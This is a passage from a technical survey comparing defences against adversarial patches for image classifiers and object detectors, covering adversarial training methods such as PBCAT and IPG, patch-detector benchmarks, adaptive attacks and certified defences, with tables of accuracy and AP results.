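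Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, store a collection of patches and update it along with the model. Each new attack starts from a stored patch rather than random pixels. To keep the collection varied, they use different step sizes for different patches, with large steps to search widely for new kinds of patch and small steps to refine existing ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that the method needs little extra computation and made traffic-light detection much more robust.

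### PBCAT

Object detection makes the search harder because one picture may contain many objects, each with its own patch. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many passes earlier methods would need for $n$ objects, with $k$ gradient steps and $t$ trial positions. The method from Rao's group would need $n \times k \times (1+t)$ passes, and the one from Wu's group $n \times (t+k)$. With ten objects, this gives 1,250 passes for Rao's method with 25 steps and four trial positions, and 800 for Wu's with 50 steps and 30 trial positions. The estimate may be too high, since one backward pass gives the gradient for every patch in the picture.

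PBCAT needs one pass per training step. It places a square at a random point in an object's box, usually near the centre. A fixed place would let the model work out where the box is from the patch. In a square box, the patch covers 16% of the area. PBCAT divides it into 64 small squares, measures the gradient in each, and keeps the half with the strongest gradients. It then adds a faint perturbation $\delta_g$ over the whole picture:

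$$x' = x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g, \qquad |\delta_p| \le 64,\quad |\delta_g| \le 4$$

The limits are on a scale of 0 to 255, so the patch perturbation $\delta_p$ can change a pixel by at most a quarter of the full range. It is added to the picture instead of replacing part of it. A real adversarial patch has no such limit, so PBCAT trains on weaker patches than the ones it is meant to stop.

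The method needs fewer backward passes because it uses each one to update both the model and the perturbations. A single pass gives the gradients for the model's parameters and for the pixels. The method repeats this update eight times on each batch of images, and goes through the training set fewer times to compensate.

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested how well it detected people. AdvPatch is a printed patch that hides the person holding it from the detector. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns for whole outfits, which the group tested on computer-generated people. The attacker knew the defence in each case. The table gives AP@0.5.

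| Training | Clean photographs, % | AdvPatch, % | AdvTexture clothing, % | AdvCaT clothing, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

None of the ten defences without this kind of training exceeded 6% against either kind of clothing, although most were designed for patches. Jedi did best of the ten against AdvPatch, with 64.4%.

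PBCAT trained with square patches but no faint perturbation had an AP of 35.4% against AdvPatch, slightly below ordinary training, and less than 2% against both kinds of clothing. Adding the faint perturbation raised AP against AdvPatch to 72.8%, and selecting squares by their gradient raised it to 77.6%. The selection mattered most for clothing. When the researchers kept a random half of the squares instead, AP against AdvTexture was only 14.2%. Doubling the width of the training patches, with 16 squares per patch, reduced AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%, perhaps because the patches hid too much of each object for the model to learn from the rest.

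The gains over ordinary training varied between object detectors. On FCOS, AP against AdvPatch rose only from 53.9% to 58.0%, but AP against AdvTexture rose from 0% to 55.1%. On DN-DETR, AP against AdvPatch rose from 2.4% to 56.3%, but AP against AdvTexture was still only 16.8%. The physical evidence is limited to four videos of people in adversarial clothing, in which the trained model found the person in most frames.

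Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight Nvidia 3090 graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint perturbations only. For the other two object detectors, PBCAT took about 50% longer. These figures exclude the time spent adversarially training the image network that PBCAT starts from, which was done on ImageNet. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO models because no such network was available for them.

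### IPG

Patch optimisation normally uses all the available images and produces one patch. Repeating the process tends to produce similar patches, so a model trained on them may remain vulnerable to others. To get more varied patches, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, optimise a patch on a random sample of about 550 images. They then draw another sample and continue from that patch, which changes to suit the new images. They add the patch from each round to their collection.

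IPG produced 25 patches against a YOLOv5 model in 113 hours on one graphics card, or about 4.5 hours each. The usual method took 49 hours to make one. The IPG patches had a slightly lower attack success rate, 60.0% compared with 66.9%, but their effects on the network's internal features were more varied.

Lee and colleagues then retrained the object detector on a mixture of clean images and images with 50 of these patches. Its AP on clean images barely changed, from 65.8% to 65.5%. Retraining cut the attack success rate of the patches used in training from 62.1% to 16.2%, but it gave little protection against new patches made for the retrained model, which succeeded 58.8% of the time.

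Even the 16.2% is doubtful, because the images with familiar patches had probably been part of the training set. A patch should not make detection easier, yet the retrained model's AP, averaged over several overlap thresholds, was 75.5% on those images and only 46.8% on clean test images.

One likely reason for the weak result is that the 50 patches stayed the same throughout training. Training on fixed patches is not strictly adversarial training, which needs new attacks as the model changes. IPG takes 4.5 hours per patch, which is far too slow to make a new one at every step, but it could supply a varied set of starting patches for a faster method.

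### No alarm, and uncertain transfer

An adversarially trained model does not signal that a patch is present or show where it is. If it classifies a stop sign correctly despite a sticker, the operator never learns of the attack, so nobody removes the sticker and an investigator has nothing to examine.

Protection is also uncertain for patches unlike those in training. Wu's group trained a face model on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture. With training rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels, its accuracy was 97.2% against patches covering 15% of the picture, 81.2% at 20% and 24.2% at 25%. Training on squares of nearly the same area lowered accuracy to 63.2% at 20% but raised it to 44.1% at 25%, so the training shape also mattered, in a way that is hard to predict.

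Training on large patches doesn't make a classifier reliable against them. The classifiers in *Vax-a-Net* were trained on patches covering up to 25% of the picture, but VGG-19 was still right only 14.7% of the time against new patches of that size. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since a patch that large often covers the object.

Training on patches sometimes also protects a model against patches that differ in shape or number. Wu's road-sign classifier trained on one square at a time but resisted the separate rectangles on the stop sign. Wu's face model also resisted adversarial eyeglass frames much better than models trained on faint perturbations did. PBCAT's results on clothing are more impressive, because the clothing covered much more of the person than the training patches did. But training on patches alone failed completely in the same test. A defender can't tell which kinds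 of transfer will work without testing them.

### No separate module and no cost at run time

Supporters of adversarial training can reply that a patch detector gives the attacker another component to exploit, while adversarial training adds none. Wu and colleagues add that even with perfect detection, someone must still decide what to do with an attacked image.

Adversarially trained models are also easier to test than removal defences. Many removal defences contain thresholds or clustering steps that block the gradient, so an attack can fail because the attacker has not found a way around them. The gradient passes through an adversarially trained model, so an ordinary white-box attack on it is already adaptive. The attack still has to run long enough, as the results after 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 show.

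Training on patches doesn't change the model's structure, so the model runs at the same speed. VGG-19 took 0.10 seconds per image both with and without the *Vax-a-Net* training, compared with 0.32 and 1.35 seconds for two removal defences. Lee and colleagues consider this speed the main advantage of robust training for real-time object detectors. The defender does the extra work beforehand and has to repeat much of it whenever they replace the model or find a new kind of attack.

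### The disputed loss of clean accuracy

Training on faint perturbations often makes a model less accurate on clean images. Of the models Wu's group trained this way, the one that best resisted the eyeglass frames had a clean accuracy below 70%, about 20 points lower than the original face model's. Measurements mostly don't show the same drawback for patch training, though many people expect it.

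| Method and task | Measure | Clean, ordinary training, % | Clean, patch training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, faces | Accuracy | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Wu, US traffic signs | Accuracy | 98.7 | 92.5 |
| Rao, CIFAR-10, best of four moves | Accuracy | 90.3 | 91.2 |
| Rao, German traffic signs, best of four moves | Accuracy | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| *Vax-a-Net*, ImageNet, Inception-ResNet-v2 | Accuracy | 78.8 | 80.3 |
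| Gittings, COCO objects, Faster R-CNN | AP | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| PBCAT, photographs of people | AP | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| IPG, COCO objects | AP | 65.8 | 65.5 |

The only large loss is on Wu's traffic signs, where the faster position search reduced it to about 3 points. In that experiment, the rectangle could go anywhere on a small picture of a sign. If it covered the digits on a 45 mph sign, the model had to learn to recognise the sign without them, which may have taught it to rely less on digits. Rao and colleagues kept patches away from the centre and report that accuracy dropped considerably when they didn't. They also kept half of every training batch clean, and the later methods also train on clean images or leave some objects without a patch.

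Rao and colleagues explain the difference from faint perturbations by arguing that a patched image is so unlike a clean one that the model can learn to handle the patch without changing how it treats clean images. Li and colleagues, however, acknowledge a slight loss for PBCAT and leave open whether some trade-off is unavoidable. They measured performance on clean images only for detecting people, although the object detector learned 80 kinds of object.

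A small loss of clean accuracy may also mean that the training achieved little. The Faster R-CNN model from Gittings's group lost only 0.4 points on clean images, but new patches still defeated it almost completely. IPG has the same weakness. The traffic-sign results from Rao's group are better evidence that a model can become robust without losing accuracy. The error rate under the strongest attack fell from 98.8% to 10.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at 97.3%. However, the patches in those tests could never cover the middle of the sign.

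## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who knows about a patch detector has to change the vision model's answer without triggering the detector. Researchers often measure detection rates on patches optimised only to change the answer, so those rates show how well the detector works against attackers who don't know about it.

A patch detector can have a very high detection rate and still offer little protection. Suppose it catches 99% of the patches from a standard attack. An attacker with a copy of the detector can make many patches, test them in private, and use one that passes. If each patch independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 300 passes is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Patches made by the same method resemble each other, so the attacker may need more attempts. But the attacker can also use the detection score to guide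 the search, which is usually much faster than generating patches until one happens to pass.

### Two goals at once

Let $s(x')$ be the detection score of a patched image, $t$ the alarm threshold and $y$ the true label. A flagging defence fails when

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad s(x') \le t$$

A test should report how often a patch both fools the classifier and avoids the alarm on the same image, because the separate rates don't determine this. If a patch fools the classifier on 50% of images and avoids the alarm on 50%, the attack could succeed on anywhere from none of the images to half of them. For a defence that removes the patch instead of raising an alarm, only the final prediction matters.

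*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* applied this kind of test to ten published methods for detecting small perturbations and bypassed all ten. Lin and colleagues expect the same weakness in patch defences, since a model added to find patches may itself be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) showed that the results of a robustness test depend heavily on what the attacker targets. The study tested methods that score how unusual an image is, using CIFAR-10 as the normal data and eight other datasets as outliers. The designers of one method, which combined adversarial training with an autoencoder, had attacked only its classifier, not its outlier score. Azizmalayeri's group attacked the scores directly, changing pixel values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and almost all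 the methods did worse than guessing.

An outlier score can do worse than guessing because an attacker can reverse the ranking. If normal images score 2 and outliers score 5, an attack that raises the normal scores by 2 and lowers the outlier scores by 2 makes the normal images look more unusual than the outliers. The attacks tested here made faint changes to whole images, so the size of the effect may differ for patches, but the flaw in the original tests would be the same.

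Azizmalayeri and colleagues then used adversarial training to make the detection score more robust. They trained a network to separate normal images from outliers, using attacked versions of both and extra outliers from a generative model. This network withstood the attacks much better than the earlier methods. A defender can therefore train a patch detector adversarially too, rather than choosing between detection and adversarial training.

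### When the gradient is missing

A threshold can stop an attack without making the defence stronger. Suppose a removal defence covers every pixel that scores above 0.5. If the attacker lowers a pixel's score from 0.9 to 0.6, the defence still covers the pixel and the final prediction stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attacker's optimisation can't use it to keep lowering the score.

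*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that attackers can often get around a threshold by replacing it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. The defence still uses the real threshold, so the attacker has to check the finished patch against it. *PatchZero* (2023) uses this technique to attack its own patch detector, which outputs a yes-or-no mask.

Random noise in a defence creates a different difficulty for the attacker, because the gradient changes each time it is computed. Averaging over $n$ runs divides the random part by $\sqrt{n}$. If the useful part of the gradient is a tenth as large as the random part, averaging 100 runs makes them about equal, and averaging 10,000 makes the useful part ten times larger. Randomness therefore increases the computation an attack needs, perhaps prohibitively if each run requires a diffusion model, but it doesn't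 prove that no attack exists.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also lists signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons. One is that random guessing finds successful attacks where the gradient search finds none. Another is that an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access. A third is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. This last sign is easy to check for with patches. A patch that covers the whole picture can be a picture of something else, so if the attack still fails, the problem must lie in the attack.

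### Attacks on SAC and PatchZero

The papers on SAC and PatchZero both consider an attacker who knows the defence. *Segment and Complete* (2021), the paper on SAC, claims that the method stays robust "even under strong adaptive attacks". The guarantee for SAC's shape-completion step holds only if the first network's mask is close enough to the patch's true outline. An adaptive attacker can try to make that mask too inaccurate for the guarantee to apply.

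*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trained its patch detector in two stages, first on patches that attacked only the vision model, then on patches that attacked the vision model and the detector together.

Feng's group found that both defences did much worse. In a later version of their paper on colour and frequency rules, they designed an adaptive attack on defences that find and remove patches. It reduced object detection accuracy from 53.6% to 6.2% with SAC, and from 68.9% to 7.0% with PatchZero. When designers say that their defence survived adaptive attacks, they may mean only the ones they tried. The attack from Feng's group is stronger evidence than the designers' own tests, because one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness that many failed attacks could not prove.

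### A benchmark of eleven defences

Most papers test defences on their own choice of patches, pictures and object detectors, so their results are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on 11 defences. They made 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors. They then applied each patch to 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, which gave 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they put a patch on every labelled person.

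The patches are less varied than you might expect from these numbers. Eight of the methods account for 88 of the 94 patches, and three of those eight are versions of one attack, T-SEA.

The table gives the average precision (AP) of the nine defences without certificates when detecting people under hiding attacks. The attacker knew the object detector but not the defence. The "lowest" column gives each defence's lowest AP across all combinations of attack and object detector.

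| Defence | Clean AP, % | Attacked AP, mean, % | Attacked AP, lowest, % | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 | 0.46 |
| Localized Gradient Smoothing | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 | 0.04 |
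| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 12.2 |

Adversarial YOLO adds "patch" to the classes a YOLO model can detect, and Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network.

The three best defences have average APs within a point of each other, but NutNet's lowest AP is about 9 points above NAPGuard's and 15 above PAD's. The lowest AP matters more than the average against an attacker who can choose the patch. NutNet is also fast enough for some real-time uses. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 1 metre while NutNet processed an image, and about 170 metres while DIFFender processed one.

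NutNet and DIFFender, the two defences with generative models, lost 3.3 and 6.2 points on clean images. SAC, Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard, which learn from example patches, lost almost nothing. When an attack is weak, the losses from a generative defence can outweigh its protection. The patches reduced YOLOv7's AP only to 65.1% on average, and it fell further to 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender.

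DIFFender came last, but this does not show that diffusion models are a poor basis for a defence. Its published code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it from the paper, and its original tests involved classifying images rather than detecting people. The results for Localized Gradient Smoothing also need care, because the group replaced the method's smoothing step with the filling method used for the other defences.

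Zheng's group also photographed 30 printed patches from different distances and angles and in different light. The attacks weakened as the camera moved away, with AP rising from 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the camera faced the patch almost directly. Most defences that had done well on digital images also did well here, but PAD fell behind several others because it often mistook people for patches and covered them. An attacker who wants to hide a person could try to exploit this.

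NutNet and PAD also worked best against a patch that imitates a person. They reduced the AP for the fake person to zero on all six object detectors tested, and NAPGuard reduced it to about 1% or less. Adversarial YOLO had almost no effect because it still recognises people and labelled the patch as one. The test used a single patch, made for YOLOv2, that had little effect on some of the other object detectors even without a defence.

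### Finding the patch and saving the prediction

In the benchmark, locating a patch accurately was only weakly related to stopping the attack. Against T-SEA patches, SAC, Adversarial YOLO and PAD all had between 21% and 24% overlap with the true patch area, but their AP was 48.8%, 56.3% and 73.6%, respectively.

A defence that covers too much can get the same overlap score as one that covers too little. Suppose a patch has 2,500 pixels. A defence that covers all of it and 7,500 clean pixels has an overlap of 2,500 / 10,000, or 25%. A defence that covers 625 of the patch's pixels and nothing else has an overlap of 625 / 2,500, also 25%. The first defence has removed the attack but may have damaged the picture, while the second has left three quarters of the patch in place.

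Zheng and colleagues found that PAD tended to cover background around the patch, while SAC tended to make small masks. The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones, but AP was lower with large patches. They recommend judging defences by the AP of the attacked object. This is sensible, but their finding that AP agrees with defence performance is close to circular, because AP and the attack success rate both measure whether the object detector still finds the person.

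How the defence fills the area matters less. Black filling worked somewhat better than grey, and repainting helped some defences and not others.

### Naturalistic patches

Two of the 13 attacks produce naturalistic patches. GNAP uses an image generator to search for a picture of a dog that fools the object detector. DM-NAP, from *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), does the same with a diffusion model. That paper reported that its patches defeat SAC, possibly because SAC learned from patches that look like noise. SAC also did little against DM-NAP in the benchmark, raising AP by only 0.2 points.

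| Attack | No defence, AP % | NutNet | PAD | NAPGuard | SAC | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 68.0 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 80.2 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.5 | 80.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 73.5 | 67.5 |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 72.1 |

Zheng and colleagues point out that the defences gained little against naturalistic patches, but these patches also do much less harm, so there was less to recover. If clean AP was about 92.7%, the naturalistic patch DM-NAP lowered it by 21.5 points, and PAD recovered 13.4 of them, or 62%. T-SEA lowered AP by 56.1 points, and PAD recovered only a slightly larger share, 66%. NAPGuard recovered 76% of the loss from T-SEA but only 13% of the loss from DM-NAP, although it was designed specifically for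 naturalistic patches.

The benchmark results also differ from those of Lin's and Ma's groups, who found that some naturalistic patches did more harm than ordinary ones against a generative defence. In the benchmark, NutNet's AP was higher under both naturalistic attacks than under any ordinary one. Whether making a patch look natural helps an attacker seems to depend on the patch and the object detector.

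Researchers had often explained the difficulty by fine detail, on the assumption that naturalistic patches have less of it. Zheng's group measured the detail in each kind of patch and found little difference. They suggest instead that naturalistic patches come from a different distribution, and support this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To calculate it, a standard network turns two sets of images into feature vectors, and the formula compares their means $\mu$ and their covariances $\Sigma$, which describe how the features vary together:

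$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A low value means the two sets are similar. For patches made to attack Faster R-CNN, the values ranged from 57 to 75 when the three ordinary kinds in the table were compared with each other, and from 149 to 173 when they were compared with the naturalistic patches.

This is a good explanation for defences trained on example patches, because if the examples all look like noise, a patch that looks like a dog is unfamiliar. The patches that TC-EGA made for YOLOv2 also support it. They are not naturalistic, but they were far from the other kinds by this measure, and NAPGuard's AP against them was only 47.5%, compared with 72.9% against T-SEA.

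The explanation is less convincing for generative defences, which compare a patch with clean images rather than with other patches. In Zheng and colleagues' measurements for Faster R-CNN, the FID between naturalistic patches and clean images was 156 to 159, compared with 91 to 127 for ordinary patches. If FID determined how well a generative defence works, naturalistic patches should have been easier to find. A more likely reason is that the autoencoder or diffusion model can reproduce a picture of a dog well, which FID does not measure.

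Training on more varied patches helped the defences that learn from examples. Zheng's group retrained SAC, Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard on part of their dataset, and AP rose by an average of 15.1 points over seven attacks. NAPGuard's AP rose from 71.4% to 85.7% against DM-NAP, and by about 21 points on adversarial cloaks and T-shirts, which were not in the training set. SAC's AP rose by 67 points on the cloaks. Without that result, the average improvement would be 12.5 points.

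More training data does not always help. When the group retrained NAPGuard on the APRICOT photographs instead, its AP on the cloaks fell from 52.2% to 43.9%.

The pattern on a patch probably mattered more than its outline in the benchmark's comparison of patch shapes. The rectangular cloak patch was the hardest of the five shapes for all nine defences, and NAPGuard scored 74.1% against a dog-shaped patch. These results complicate Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that NAPGuard performs poorly on irregular shapes because it can only draw rectangular boxes.

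### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

Zheng's group also attacked the defences directly. They report that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, and that SAC was easy to bypass while PAD stayed relatively robust. DIFFender held up better than NutNet. Localized Gradient Smoothing was vulnerable because an attacker can make a patch smoother without losing much of its effect. Jedi and Zmask did better, which the group attributes to their looking for properties a patch seems to need, either high entropy or strong activity inside the network. An attacker who suppresses these properties weakens the attack. The barely visible patches in *IAP* got past several defences, which casts some doubt on how generally this explanation holds.

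The attacks were not equally demanding. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the defences' original papers. Designers have little reason to publish a defence that fails their own attack, so surviving the same attack again adds limited evidence. For NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, Zheng and colleagues optimised the patch against the defence's output. They could not do this for PAD because they could not obtain gradients through its segmentation model, so they required the patch to match its surroundings, which they expected would make it harder for PAD to find.

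PAD's result does not establish Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that complex or random defences are relatively robust. They tested one indirect way of evading PAD, and a different constraint on the patch might work better. An attacker could also approximate the missing gradient, or search by trial and error without one. At 30 seconds per image, 10,000 trials would take about three and a half days on one machine, which is inconvenient but possible. That processing time also makes PAD impractical for most of the systems it might protect.

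DIFFender's randomness is similar, since an attacker with enough computing power can average out the noise in the gradient. The benchmark reused the 100-step attack by Kang's group, and the adversarial training results from Rao's group show that stopping after 100 steps can be misleading. An unusually robust defence should also have a high AP under attack, but DIFFender averaged only 56.2% against patches made without any knowledge of it. Its AP may have fallen little under the adaptive attack because it was already low.

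Randomness can even help an attacker who gets several chances. If a fake stop sign gets past the defence in 20% of frames, and the defence draws new random numbers for each frame, the chance that the sign gets through at least once in ten frames is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. One success might be enough if the car stores the signs it detects. The same randomness would work against a hiding attack, however.

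### Certified defences in the benchmark

The benchmark included two certified defences for object detectors. DetectorGuard aims to prove that a hiding attack will either fail or set off an alarm. *Segment and Complete* notes that it does not locate or remove the patch. ObjectSeeker runs the object detector on many partly covered copies of the image and combines the results.

With one T-SEA patch per image and YOLOv3 as the object detector, AP was 68.5% with DetectorGuard and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, both certified defences, compared with 87.4% with NutNet and 86.6% with PAD. Adding a second patch lowered AP by less than half a point for the certified defences, 3.4 points for NutNet and 6.3 points for PAD. ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, and the benchmark includes no results for either certified defence with three patches.

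T-SEA was not designed to defeat any of the defences, so NutNet's 87.4% is an optimistic estimate that a better attack could reduce. These figures therefore do not show that NutNet is safer. A fair comparison would compare the certified defence's guaranteed performance with NutNet's performance under the strongest adaptive attack available, and the benchmark measures neither for this purpose.

### Patches missing from the training set

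A patch detector can fail on patches that differ from those it was trained on, even when nobody is trying to evade it. *The Unseen Adversaries* measured this in 2026 with ten patches, each pasted onto 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO. A standard network, either VGG-16 or a vision transformer, turned each image into a feature vector, which a simple classifier used to predict whether the image contained a patch.

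When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. When the researchers trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy fell to 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Guessing would get about half right. The vision transformer did better than VGG-16 on these unfamiliar patches, although VGG-16 had done better on familiar ones. A defender who chose the method that scored highest on familiar patches would have picked one of the worst for unfamiliar ones.

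The detector's accuracy also depended on which patch it had learned from, ranging from 73% to 86% on COCO with the vision transformer. Adding random noise to the test images lowered average accuracy by another 5 to 6 points. The noise also made the patches more effective against most image classifiers. On ResNet-18, for example, the attack success rate rose from 46.1% to 78.3%.

A detector with 80% accuracy would be of little use in practice. If it caught 80% of patched images and raised false alarms on 20% of clean ones, and 1 image in 10,000 carried a patch, only about 1 alarm in 2,500 would be real. Detecting a new attacker's patch is probably harder still, because all ten test patches came from one collection and were optimised against the same three classifiers, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble the new patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* warns that high accuracy on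 familiar patches "can provide a false sense of security", and its tests did not include an attacker who tried to avoid detection.

### Judging a published claim

The following details show how much weight a reported detection rate or accuracy under attack can bear.

- Who attacked the defence? An attack designed by another group is better evidence than the designers' own, and better than another group rerunning the designers' attack.
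- What did the attacker know? "White-box" may mean access to the vision model only. The paper should say whether the attacker also had the patch detector and its threshold, and whether the patch was optimised against the whole system.
- How hard did the attacker try? The success rate should have stopped rising as the researchers added steps, starting points and patch positions. If the defence is random or blocks the gradient, the paper should explain how the attack dealt with that.
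- What was the false alarm rate at the threshold used for the detection rate? The clean images should resemble those the system will see, including things like foliage and printed shirts. For a removal defence, the equivalent is the loss of accuracy or AP on clean images.
- Which patches did the test include? A convincing test varies the size, shape and number of patches, includes naturalistic ones and some made by a method absent from training, and reports the worst result as well as the average.

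## Detection and adversarial training measured side by side

Few experiments test a patch detector and an adversarially trained model against the same attack. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, for example, includes no defence that adversarially trains the protected model. Cosgrove and colleagues made an early comparison of the two approaches in 2020.

The comparison covered three models based on VGG-16: an ordinary one, one adversarially trained on patches with code from Rao's group, and a CompNet, which models each part of an image as either object or outlier. The CompNet was not trained on adversarial patches.

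### Vehicles

Both attacks were black-box. Texture PatchAttack uses a ready-made dictionary of textures, each optimised to produce a particular prediction. For every image, it trains a small network to pick a texture, crop it and place it. Sparse-RS instead builds a patch pixel by pixel for each image, making up to 10,000 random changes.

The ordinary model labelled 98.8% of the clean vehicle images from PASCAL3D+ correctly, the patch-trained model 96.0%, and CompNet 98.2%. The table gives the attack success rates. The area is the total for all patches.

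| Attack | Patches | Area, % of image | Ordinary, % | Patch-trained, % | CompNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture PatchAttack | 1 | 1 | 33.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 |
| Texture PatchAttack | 1 | 10 | 91.6 | 34.2 | 7.8 |
| Texture PatchAttack | 1 | 50 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 71.8 |
| Texture PatchAttack | 4 | 10 | 95.4 | 79.5 | 24.9 |
| Texture PatchAttack | 8 | 10 | 94.1 | 95.7 | 49.2 |
| Sparse-RS | 1 | 10 | 99.6 | 75.4 | 18.0 |

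The CompNet did best in every row, and also when the attacker had to cause one particular wrong label. In these targeted attacks, one texture patch succeeded 2.4% of the time against the CompNet, 8.6% against the patch-trained model and 52.6% against the ordinary model.

Splitting the same area into eight patches removed all the benefit of adversarial training, probably because Rao's method trains on one patch at a time. The split also weakened the CompNet. Each location on the CompNet's grid depends on a region about 100 pixels wide. One patch covering 10% of the image can therefore affect a little over half of the locations, while eight scattered patches can affect nearly all of them.

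### Traffic signs

On German traffic signs, the patches covered only 1% of the image, and the CompNet's advantage was much less clear. The attack success rate excludes signs the model already misread, so it can make an inaccurate model look good. The last two columns correct for this by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed.

| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Texture PatchAttack success, % | Sparse-RS success, % | Accuracy under PatchAttack, % | Accuracy under Sparse-RS, % |
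|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Patch-trained | 95.5 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| CompNet | 61.7 | 23.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| Finetuned CompNet with ordinary network, threshold 0.99 | 85.1 | 36.4 | 66.0 | 54.1 | 28.9 |
| Finetuned CompNet with ordinary network, threshold 0.95 | 93.0 | 64.4 | 75.8 | 33.1 | 22.5 |

The plain CompNet resists attacks well, but it misclassifies more than a third of clean signs. The version with 93.0% clean accuracy uses an ordinary network's prediction whenever that network's confidence is high enough, but it loses most of the advantage over adversarial training. Under Sparse-RS, its accuracy is only 2.8 points higher than the patch-trained model's, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 test signs. Under Texture PatchAttack, its accuracy is about 14 points higher.

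The patch-trained model did surprisingly badly. In tests by Rao's group, training on patches cut the error rate on the same kind of signs to about 10%, even though the patches were larger and the attacker had the model's gradients. But those patches could never cover the middle of the sign, while Cosgrove's attacks searched for the most damaging position. Cosgrove's group also trained on randomly placed patches, which are weaker than the ones in its tests, because training on Texture PatchAttack would have taken too much computation. Training on stronger patches might therefore have narrowed the gap.

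The CompNet might also do worse against a stronger attacker. Both attacks could only query the models, and neither targeted the outlier model. A white-box attacker could use the CompNet's gradients to make a patch imitate the wrong class, and the 7.8% attack success rate on vehicles is weak evidence of how well the CompNet would withstand that.

### Training the patch detector instead

The paper that introduced SAC, a defence that finds and removes patches, compares it with adversarial training against an attacker who knows the defence. On everyday photographs from COCO with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, average precision (AP) was 14.4% without a defence, 18.6% with an adversarially trained object detector and 44.0% with SAC. Adversarial training also lowered AP on clean images from 49.0% to 40.2%, while SAC left it unchanged.

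The object detector trained for only ten rounds because each round took about 32 hours on ten graphics cards. SAC's patch detector needed about three hours on one card and another eight hours on ten cards, so SAC did far better for the computation it used.

However, most of SAC's protection also came from adversarial training. When the patch detector was trained only on a fixed set of attacked images, AP was 18.7%, about the same as with the adversarially trained object detector. AP rose to 40.5% when the patch detector was then trained on new patches optimised to evade it. Completing the shape of the patch added the last 3.5 points. *Segment and Complete* explains that this training needs only the position of the patch, not object labels, and that the patch detector is much smaller than the object detector.

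Feng's group later broke SAC with a stronger adaptive attack. Since they did not run the same attack on the adversarially trained object detector, it is unclear whether SAC would still outperform that detector.

### A newer comparison on 3D objects

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on computer-rendered views of scanned objects, with a patch covering 20% of the object's bounding box when seen from the front. In the table, the standard attack is MIM, a common gradient method, and the adaptive attack targets the defence as well as the model.

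| Defence | Clean accuracy, % | Standard attack success, % | Adaptive attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PatchZero | 88.0 | 5.3 | 80.7 |
| Adversarial training (Wu's method) | 87.3 | 6.6 | 59.8 |
| SAC | 88.0 | 10.3 | 57.0 |
| DIFFender | 80.2 | 20.6 | 45.1 |
| PAD | 87.2 | 25.3 | 90.5 |
| Yang's defence | 88.9 | 3.2 | 29.0 |

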